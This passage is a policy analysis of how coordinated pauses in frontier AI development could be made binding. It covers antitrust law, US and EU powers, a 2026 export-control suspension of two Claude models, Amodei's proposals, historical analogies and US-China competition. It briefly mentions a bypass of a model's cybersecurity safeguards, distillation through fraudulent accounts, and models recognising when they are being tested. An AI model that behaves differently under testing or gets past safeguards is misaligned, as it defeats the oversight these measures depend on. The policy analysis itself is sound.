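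A and B can publish a list of developers that meet their standard and leave D off it, as long as the list is accurate. Each can also decide independently whether to sell to C, and can ban distillation in its terms of service. But if they agree not to sell C access to their models until C joins the pause, they are jointly refusing to sell in order to force a competitor to withhold products, and C would have a strong antitrust case. A small developer that builds its products on A's and B's models might have no other supplier.

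A and B would also take a serious antitrust risk by jointly asking a chip maker or cloud provider to stop supplying D, although the supplier may choose its own customers. Foreign developers can sue too if a boycott costs them business in the United States. However, antitrust law generally allows A and B to jointly ask Congress for a law that binds C and D, even if they hope to gain from it.

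## Pauses required by law

If Congress passed a law requiring AI developers to pause, hypothetical developer C would have to comply even if it had never agreed to, which no contract between hypothetical developers A and B could achieve. A law also removes most of the antitrust problem, but only within its own territory. If American law made A and B withhold a model from American customers, and they then agreed to withhold it from European ones too, the European Commission could treat that agreement as a cartel.

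Neither the United States nor the European Union has passed a law that creates a coordinated pause. Their existing laws give officials weaker powers. But in June 2026, the US government used export controls to get two models taken off the market.

### Four legal powers

A law can give officials several kinds of power over a dangerous model. In the hypothetical hacking test used earlier, A's model succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts and B's in 25.

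- Demanding information: A has to tell an agency about the 60 successes.
- Requiring tests: A has to let the agency or a licensed tester examine the model.
- Blocking one model: the agency can order A to withhold the model or take it off the market.
- Halting a class: the agency can order every developer to withhold any model that succeeds at least 20 times, which stops B as well.

Only the power to halt a whole class of models creates a coordinated pause directly. An agency that can block only single models could approximate a coordinated pause by sending an order to each developer, but it would have to justify each order separately. If it needed six weeks to test one developer's model and justify an order, that developer could sell the model for six weeks after a competitor had stopped.

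| Law | Demand information | Require tests | Block one model | Halt a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes | Yearly audits from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the EU | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |

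None of these measures allows one developer's test result to pause another developer's model.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a pause by holding large developers to their own frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, which they must publish and follow. If A's framework promised to withhold any model that failed a certain test, the state's attorney general could sue A for releasing one. But A can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office has no duty to warn other developers and cannot order anyone to stop.

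The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois adds outside audits, but the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework and can't block a model either.

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, and it has been able to use them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Before that, it may hold talks with the provider and turn any resulting promises into binding commitments.

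The Commission could use A's failed test as a reason to examine B's model, but it would still need grounds for acting against B. Its powers also apply mainly to models on the European market. The act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches that market, so A could often keep using a withheld model to build the next one.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their strongest models before release. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with trusted partners (Mondaq, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*). The public may wait longer, because general release usually follows the partner stage (Fenwick,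 *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*).

The review can delay a release only if the developer cooperates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order explicitly states that it does not require models to be licensed or cleared. An earlier draft, also voluntary, allowed 90 days for review. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) reports that technology companies wanted only 14.

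Voluntary review still gives officials a lot of discretion. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the director of the National Security Agency would have too much say over which models qualify. He said in CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* that the government could use this discretion against companies it was in dispute with, such as Anthropic. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government acted against Anthropic, though it used a different power and gave a specific security reason.

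### How the government suspended Fable 5

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Export controls can apply inside the country because US rules may treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export.

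Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to sort them by nationality, although the department had not ordered it to cut off Americans. Officials were concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

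The government later let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The word "approve" is odd because the administration's executive order, signed four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any system of approval.

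The directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so rivals could keep selling their models, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale. The restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer were a separate action. To create a coordinated pause this way, the department would have had to send similar directives to every developer with a comparable model.

Export controls let the department act quickly and, by covering Anthropic's foreign employees, restrict internal use, which most AI laws barely regulate. But a developer with only American staff and customers could have continued as before. Export controls also do little once a developer has published a model's weights.

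The lack of published criteria is a bigger weakness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to replace such improvised decisions with clear powers. In June he argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported. His outline of November 2026 extends this to training and internal use. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

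- Risk assessment: developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
- Testing and audits: government agencies or licensed outside bodies test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
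- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer has to accept them.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. An agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
- Pacing the frontier: regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

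Amodei also considered pacing development by limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. According to UA.News, he prefers capability thresholds set by a regulator. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them. One candidate for setting them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models.

Pacing by capability thresholds is the closest of the five to a coordinated pause. If all frontier developers faced the same threshold, the hypothetical developer A would have to stop in January and B in March, when B's model became as dangerous as A's had been in January. A's result would not stop B any sooner, so the rule works like the fixed capability limit described earlier. C could continue, because Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies.

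Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would need a clear procedure for blocking a model, which would correct one of the main faults of the June suspension. Amodei would also let states set stricter rules in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. California could then presumably require a longer pause than Congress does, and a developer that uses one model nationwide might follow the strictest state's rules.

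### How much a 60- to 90-day wait would slow development

The wait restricts internal deployment, which a release pause leaves unrestricted. Human researchers would have time to study a new model before it was used to help develop the next one. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 180 days, and each new model makes research 25 per cent faster than the previous one. Without a wait, the developer works at 1.25 times its old speed for the whole 180 days. If it must wait 90 days before using the new model, it works at the old speed for half the time, so its average speed falls to 1.125 times the old speed, a reduction of 10 per cent. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would reduce the average by 25 per cent. The wait slows research more as models contribute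 more to it, which is a good property, but its effect is fairly weak until then.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the proposed periods too short. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation supports him if the regulator never extends the wait. The power to double or triple the wait would make the regulator much more effective, but only if it were willing to use that power against powerful companies.

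Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a more basic objection: nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so judging models one at a time would give companies approval while they continued to act dangerously. This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on tests, especially if models can recognise when they are being tested. The objection is weaker against the 60- to 90-day wait, which would apply to a greatly improved model even if it passed every test.

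Anthropic's lobbying gives another reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that the company had supported only one federal bill. The bill's October draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, including the part on state laws, according to UA.News. Amodei says he will make the five principles one of his top priorities. Anthropic's response to an actual bill with these powers will be better evidence than the essay or the leaked draft.

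### Weaker powers and an outright ban

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework proposes national rules based on the state laws, a stronger CAISI, and a plan to make society more resilient to AI risks. CAISI would evaluate frontier systems and inform decisions about them. The blueprint would help the government recognise a dangerous model, but evaluating a model does not by itself give it the power to stop that model. According to UA.News, OpenAI's later statement on limits to superintelligence does not explain the government's role either.

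A compulsory test does little if the tester runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could release the model without the evaluation. In the earlier example of 30 models and ten tests a month, a one-month deadline would let developers release 20 models untested.

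Other proposals include a power to block models, with limits meant to prevent its abuse. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants compulsory vetting before release but says any decision to block a model should be temporary and reversible. ARI proposes that the government go to court to stop a model's development, internal use or release if other safeguards fail. A judge would give the developer a fair hearing, and courts can issue emergency orders within days. But a lawsuit against one developer would not bind another, so the government would need a separate case against each developer in a coordinated pause.

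Free-speech law may make such safeguards necessary. American courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication, and a developer could argue that its code or weights are speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the question remains open. A short pause with prompt review by a judge would probably be easier to defend than an indefinite ban on publishing weights.

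Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the government had comprehensive rules in place. The pause would bind followers as well as the leader without waiting for anyone to fail a test, which answers Westover and Sheffield's objection. But the rules would be complicated, and opponents could prolong the pause by delaying them.

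Calls for new restrictions were growing in late 2026. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. A new majority in Congress would still face President Trump, who had rejected a slowdown. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### The funding pause on virus research

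In October 2014, the US government halted funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments expected to make certain viruses more harmful or easier to spread. It did so without a new law. Accidents at federal laboratories had helped prompt the decision, although they involved other kinds of work. Laboratories doing gain-of-function research therefore had to stop partly because of mistakes made elsewhere, much as hypothetical developer B would pause after A's failed test.

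The US pause on funding gain-of-function virus research was binding only on researchers who needed federal money. The government asked privately funded laboratories to stop voluntarily, but it had no grants to withhold from them. Even for federally funded work, the first definition was too broad. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health later let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, after more than three years, when the government introduced a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them.

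A government could copy this approach by buying AI services only from developers that observe a pause. Suppose the hypothetical developer A earned $2 billion a year, or 5 per cent of its revenue, from federal contracts, and C earned nothing from them. The threat of losing these contracts might persuade A to wait, but it would give C no reason to. The long wait for new rules during the 2014 pause is also a reason for concern about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would affect far more people and threaten much more commercial revenue.

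### Compulsory membership for stockbrokers

American stockbroking shows one way to bind small companies without the government writing every rule. The National Association of Securities Dealers began in 1939 as a voluntary body that set standards for brokers. Firms could choose not to join, and from the 1960s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, had to supervise those that didn't directly. In 1983 Congress required nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join such a body. The association's successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has more than 3,000 member firms, most of them small.

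Brokers must join FINRA to do business, so even small ones cannot escape its rules. The SEC must approve most of those rules and can overturn FINRA's disciplinary decisions. Small firms elect three members of the board, the same number as large firms. These arrangements make it harder for the largest firms to write rules that suit only themselves.

Congress could similarly require AI developers to join a body that chooses a shared auditor and can order a coordinated pause. The hypothetical developer C would then have to follow a standard it had never accepted, but it could vote on who sets that standard. The signatories of the White House accord already meet to agree on standards, and a membership law would add the smaller companies that can now ignore their decisions.

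SEC supervision also gives brokers some protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. But the exchange's members had used self-regulation to keep their prices up for generations, and the SEC did not abolish fixed commissions until 1975. The government would therefore have to supervise an AI body strictly enough to stop its members from using pauses to protect their sales.

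A private body may also need the government's approval before it stops a company from doing business. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the Constitution probably did not allow a private organisation to put a firm out of business before any government review. An order to withhold one model is less drastic than expulsion, but it could have a similar effect on a company like C, which has few products. An AI body would face less legal risk if a regulator confirmed each pause within days.

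### Whether a wait favours developers that are behind

The leading developer could object that a legal wait helps its followers catch up. That depends on whether the followers have to wait too. Suppose developer A finishes a model on 1 January, and developer B finishes an equally strong one on 1 March. Each model makes its developer's research 25 per cent faster. The table shows the change in A's lead, measured in days of work at the old speed.

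| Rule | A uses its model from | B uses its model from | Change in A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1 January | 1 March | Grows by 15 days |
| 90 days for both | 1 April | 30 May | Grows by 15 days |
| 90 days only for models that advance the frontier | 1 April | 1 March | Shrinks by 8 days |

If both wait, A still gets its usual advantage, only later. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, B doesn't have to wait, because its model only matches A's. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait has this narrower scope. Descriptions of Amodei's legal version refer to models with much greater capabilities, which could mean greater than the developer's previous model or greater than anyone's. Congress could avoid the problem by tying the wait to a fixed level of capability, so that B would also have to wait in March.

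Voluntary waits also cover only the developers that choose them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that, the day before Amodei announced the 14-day wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A legal wait would cover Google as well, which would remove Anthropic's disadvantage.

The objection is much stronger against a block on training that lasts until a developer meets a safety standard. A would stop at the danger threshold in January, while B could keep improving its models until they reached the same threshold in March. B would then have to meet the standard before going further, so it would overtake A only if its safeguards were ready first.

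In the dispute over the June executive order, Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against the 90-day review while OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026). Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies had models that generally trailed OpenAI's, so the two should have favoured the review if a wait mainly helped developers who were behind. Their opposition is only weak evidence that they did not expect this benefit, because the review was voluntary and executives may object to regulation for many reasons. They said they worried that 90 days would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones, which the order did not cover.

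## Reaching developers who have not agreed

American law cannot require the hypothetical developer D, which works in another country, to withhold a model. But D needs chips, rented computers, stronger models to learn from and customers, and other people control much of its access to these. A government or a group of companies can restrict that access to slow D down or make staying outside a pause less profitable.

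### Chips, cloud computing, model access and customers

Advanced chips have the fewest suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments can therefore restrict sales worldwide. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, performs about 4e14 operations a second in practice. For each hypothetical developer to finish its largest run in 90 days, A would need about 320,000 H100s, B 160,000, C 9,600 and D 26,000.

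Restrictions on new chips work slowly because developers keep the chips they already have. Suppose D owns 26,000 chips and needs a 2e26 FLOP training run to match A's withheld model. It plans to rent another 38,000 chips, train for three months and test for one, which accounts for its four-month lag. If it can't rent them, training takes about seven and a half months and the lag grows to eight and a half. If D then learns to train with a third less compute, the lag falls to six months. A ban that takes effect after D has finished training doesn't affect that model.

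Developers also get around chip controls. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate that reports of smuggling and loopholes were a sign that vast quantities of advanced American AI technology had slipped past the controls. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was trying to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home, while its AI companies looked for ways to do more with less computing power.

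Cloud companies can act much faster, since they can close a customer's account within a day. Small developers depend on them most, because large ones often own data centres or have long contracts. But a foreign developer can rent American chips from a data centre in a third country, or through a company that hides who the customer is. Bills before Congress, including the Remote Access Security Act (reviewed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*), would close some of these gaps.

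A and B control access to their own models and can cut off a customer in minutes. Losing access would most affect developers that build products on these models or train on their outputs. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms based in China and other restricted regions, according to Chhabra (2025). Excluded customers can still use false accounts or buy access from a reseller.

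Governments and large buyers can restrict a developer's access to customers by banning its model, refusing to buy it or requiring companies to disclose that they use it. New rules usually take months, though a website can remove a model in a day. A developer that depends on sales is more vulnerable to these measures than one backed by a rich parent company or a state.

The table shows what each control could do if the government and companies in A's country used it. It assumes that C earns 90 per cent of its revenue there and D earns 30 per cent, or $90 million each.

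| Control | Invented developer C | Invented developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | No effect, since C buys at home | Slows later models, after months |
| Cloud accounts | Stops most training within days | Stops only what D rents from companies or countries that cooperate |
| Access to A's and B's models | Could end products built on them at once | Slows distillation, unless D finds a reseller |
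| Domestic market | C loses $90 million of its $100 million | D loses $90 million of its $300 million, and free copies stay in use |

Export licences are the only control that works on D and not on C. The other three are strongest against C, but national law can bind C anyway, and C matters less to the length of a pause. If A and B used these controls jointly without a law, they would also risk antitrust claims for a group boycott.

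### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known case of an agreement that drew in countries that had at first refused. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987. It could take effect only after at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, and it did so in January 1989.

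Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of that date. From 1993 they could not export CFCs to non-members either, and they stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained them. A country outside the treaty could keep trading if it showed that it met the same limits.

The trade ban reversed the usual reward for free riding. Suppose joining the treaty costs a country $30 million, and staying out costs it $1 million in lost trade for each per cent of the world market that members account for. The country saves $10 million by staying out if members account for 20 per cent of the market, but loses $30 million if they account for 60 per cent. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries, whereas in Barrett's model of an agreement without trade measures, an outsider gains more as others join.

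Trade pressure alone would have offered little to developing countries, which had caused only a small part of the damage and also wanted refrigerators. The treaty let those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year meet each deadline ten years late. China and India still stayed out, because nobody had promised to pay for the switch to other chemicals.

In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have seven seats each on the fund's committee, and its decisions need a majority of both groups. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion. The protocol's membership grew from about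 30 in January 1989 to 196 in 2009, by which time every member of the United Nations had joined.

The effect of the trade ban is hard to separate from that of the money, because most large countries joined before the export ban began. Industry also helped the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could earn money from the substitutes. A developer in a release pause has no such substitute to sell in place of the withheld model, although A can keep selling its older ones.

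### What an AI agreement could copy

A trade clause for AI could cover chips and cloud computing. Members would supply them only to developers that observe the pause. As in the ozone treaty, an outsider could keep its supply by showing that it complied. D could then have its models tested and keep buying chips even if its government never signed. A fund could pay for the tests and for part of D's lost sales. A grace period like the treaty's ten years could apply to audits and reports, but not to the duty to withhold.

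The largest difference is that software crosses borders without passing through customs. CFCs travelled in cylinders, so officers could seize them when smugglers brought them into the United States in the 1990s. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, and anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download it in a little over two hours. A copied model also needs no resupply, unlike a refrigerator that leaks its gas.

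A ban on D's models in member countries would therefore cost D some sales without keeping the models out. Criminals would keep using them after law-abiding companies stopped. If the American site Hugging Face removed D's weights, people could still get them from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba, or from one another.

Products made with a model are even harder to recognise. The ozone treaty's members considered banning electronics that factories had cleaned with CFCs, but dropped the idea because the finished goods contained no trace of the gas. Customs officers would have the same problem with a program written using D's model.

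### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also have a problem with outsiders. A customer could try to buy the parts of a dangerous virus, so in 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium says its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. But someone with bad intentions needs only one supplier outside the consortium that doesn't screen, and a small supplier can save money and deliver sooner by not screening.

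Screening is also unreliable where it exists. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the order. Free software now removes most of the cost of screening for small suppliers, but it cannot help with desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

The US government has tried to reach the remaining suppliers through their customers. Its 2010 guidance was voluntary, but in April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would require anyone with federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen, starting in spring 2025. On 5 May 2025, just as the requirement was due to begin, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The office missed that deadline.

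Attempts to bind the suppliers directly are more recent. The European Commission proposed compulsory rules in December 2025. Early in 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require all suppliers in the United States to screen. The consortium has maintained a voluntary standard among large companies for well over a decade, but it has never got all the small ones to follow it.

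Cloud companies could form a similar consortium and check what their largest customers are training. The gap might matter less in cloud computing, because few small cloud companies have the 38,000 chips that D needs at once, whereas any supplier can fill a small order for a short piece of DNA. C needs only 9,600 chips for its largest run, so it would find an alternative more easily.

A rule for government-funded buyers would do less. A university that downloads D's weights pays D nothing, so D loses a user but no revenue when the university stops using them.

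### Controls on Chinese developers in 2026

The United States has used its control over chips more than any other, though not consistently. It keeps the most advanced chips from China, but President Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, an older model. Analysts in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* say the main constraint is China's supply of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. A government that restricts an input has to expect its rival to retaliate with restrictions of its own.

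On 16 November the Commerce Department introduced a rule aimed at rented chips. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule should make it harder for someone in D's position to find the extra 38,000 chips, but data centres that already have chips can presumably keep renting them out unless another rule prohibits it.

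The companies have done more than the government about distillation. In February Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect attempts to extract it.

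Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The company also expects attackers to find ways around the measures. Hiding a model's reasoning protects coding skills least, because a customer can still train another model on the code it writes and the steps it takes, using tests to check the results.

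The US government has mostly made threats. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation (PBS, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). Officials had also considered using the Entity List, which bars American companies from dealing with listed organisations without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists security warnings and limits on government purchases as other options. By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

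A month later, officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the three most used models on OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace, in October were Chinese, and that even a US government website had used a Chinese model. Disclosure might embarrass a well-known company, but a start-up that needs a cheap model has less to fear from it.

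### The dispute over open-weight models

Restrictions on Chinese models would also affect American companies that sell or use open models. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed a letter against "premature restrictions", which they said would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, 2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open weights more freely (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

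OpenAI and Google signed the letter after first abstaining, but Anthropic did not sign. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that a ban would do little about the real threat because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants chip controls, action against distillation, and mandatory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

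The New York Times, however, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately pressing for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei's denial and the report can both be true, since restricting some open models is not the same as banning open weights. Both companies face cheaper Chinese competitors, so officials have reason to check their security claims independently. But Amodei's point about criminals is right whatever his motives, and it weakens the case for using market bans to make a pause work.

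Trying to deny foreigners access to models can also backfire. The export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June may have helped Chinese competitors, according to TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026). A customer who suddenly loses a model because of a government order has good reason to keep a downloaded one as a backup.

### Chinese replies and the September dialogue

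Chinese state media treated the call for pacing as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, saw it as a plan to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of global AI governance. They could point to the plan itself, which asks democracies to agree among themselves first and to keep their lead as large as possible.

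The two governments were nevertheless talking. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day but wrote "AI" throughout, as the texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The channel could carry a warning that a model had failed a test, but neither text obliges anyone to act on it.

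Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI but gave no details (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

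At the same summit, Trump said that the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi risked little by saying this while Trump was refusing, so his words are weak evidence that China would accept a pause. They make it harder, however, to claim that China has already ruled one out.

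The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a modest next step, in which the government would use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways of verifying them. The two countries could then act faster if they later wanted a pause.

### Whether an unbound rival makes a pause futile

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks's argument against slowing down: the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." If American developers wait and Chinese developers don't, the same dangerous models will arrive slightly later, from companies that American regulators can't supervise.

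Amodei accepted much of this argument in 2025. He told ChinaTalk that export controls might create a lead of, say, two years, and that the United States could spend six months of it on safety. In late 2026 the lead is about six months, so spending that long on safety would use up most or all of it.

The opposing case starts from the American advantage in computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimated in October that the United States has nine times as much AI computing as China. It puts the advantage of one leading American laboratory over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1, enough for research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of its own computing. It could also use a slowdown to protect its secrets, since its lead would be worth little if they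 were easy to steal.

Estimates of the advantage vary with what people count. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one before accounting for the better quality of American chips. ChinaTalk cites IFP's figure of 16 to 1 for the leading laboratories. These estimates all favour the United States, but Parrack's argument would weaken if export controls failed or if China pooled its computing in a single project while American companies kept competing with each other.

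ChinaTalk adds that Chinese developers owe much of their speed to American ones. They distill American models, copy proven methods, and buy training data after the price has dropped. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 without this help. It concludes that longer waits before release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. mtslive's *America First* similarly suggests that coordination among American laboratories might be enough by itself, but calls this speculation because nobody has measured how much foreign models depend on American releases.

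D's lag may therefore grow once A stops releasing models. Suppose half of D's progress comes from learning from A's latest models, and that the models already on sale keep D at full speed for two months. D covers half the distance in that time. It then works at half speed and needs four more months, so it arrives in month 6 instead of month 4. This makes a three-month pause safer, but a nine-month pause still fails because D arrives before it ends.

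D can end a release pause while it is still behind A, although much of the argument about China concerns who leads. The futility argument is therefore correct only for pauses longer than the nearest outsider's lag. If D is probably six months behind but may be only four, a three-month pause is reasonable and a five-month pause is risky.

Waiting for a bigger lead could postpone every pause. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the Centre for the Governance of AI reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and she fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating speed. The government could avoid this by stating in advance how long a pause a given measured lead would permit.

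### Why a follower might join

A developer that is behind may accept a pause if it expects to fall further behind without one. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* compares Chinese developers with the Soviet Union at the start of nuclear arms talks in the late 1960s. In its account, the Soviets were slightly behind in the means of delivering warheads, and they preferred a freeze that locked in a small American lead to a race that might widen it. A release pause reassures a follower less than an arms freeze does, because the leader can keep improving its models internally.

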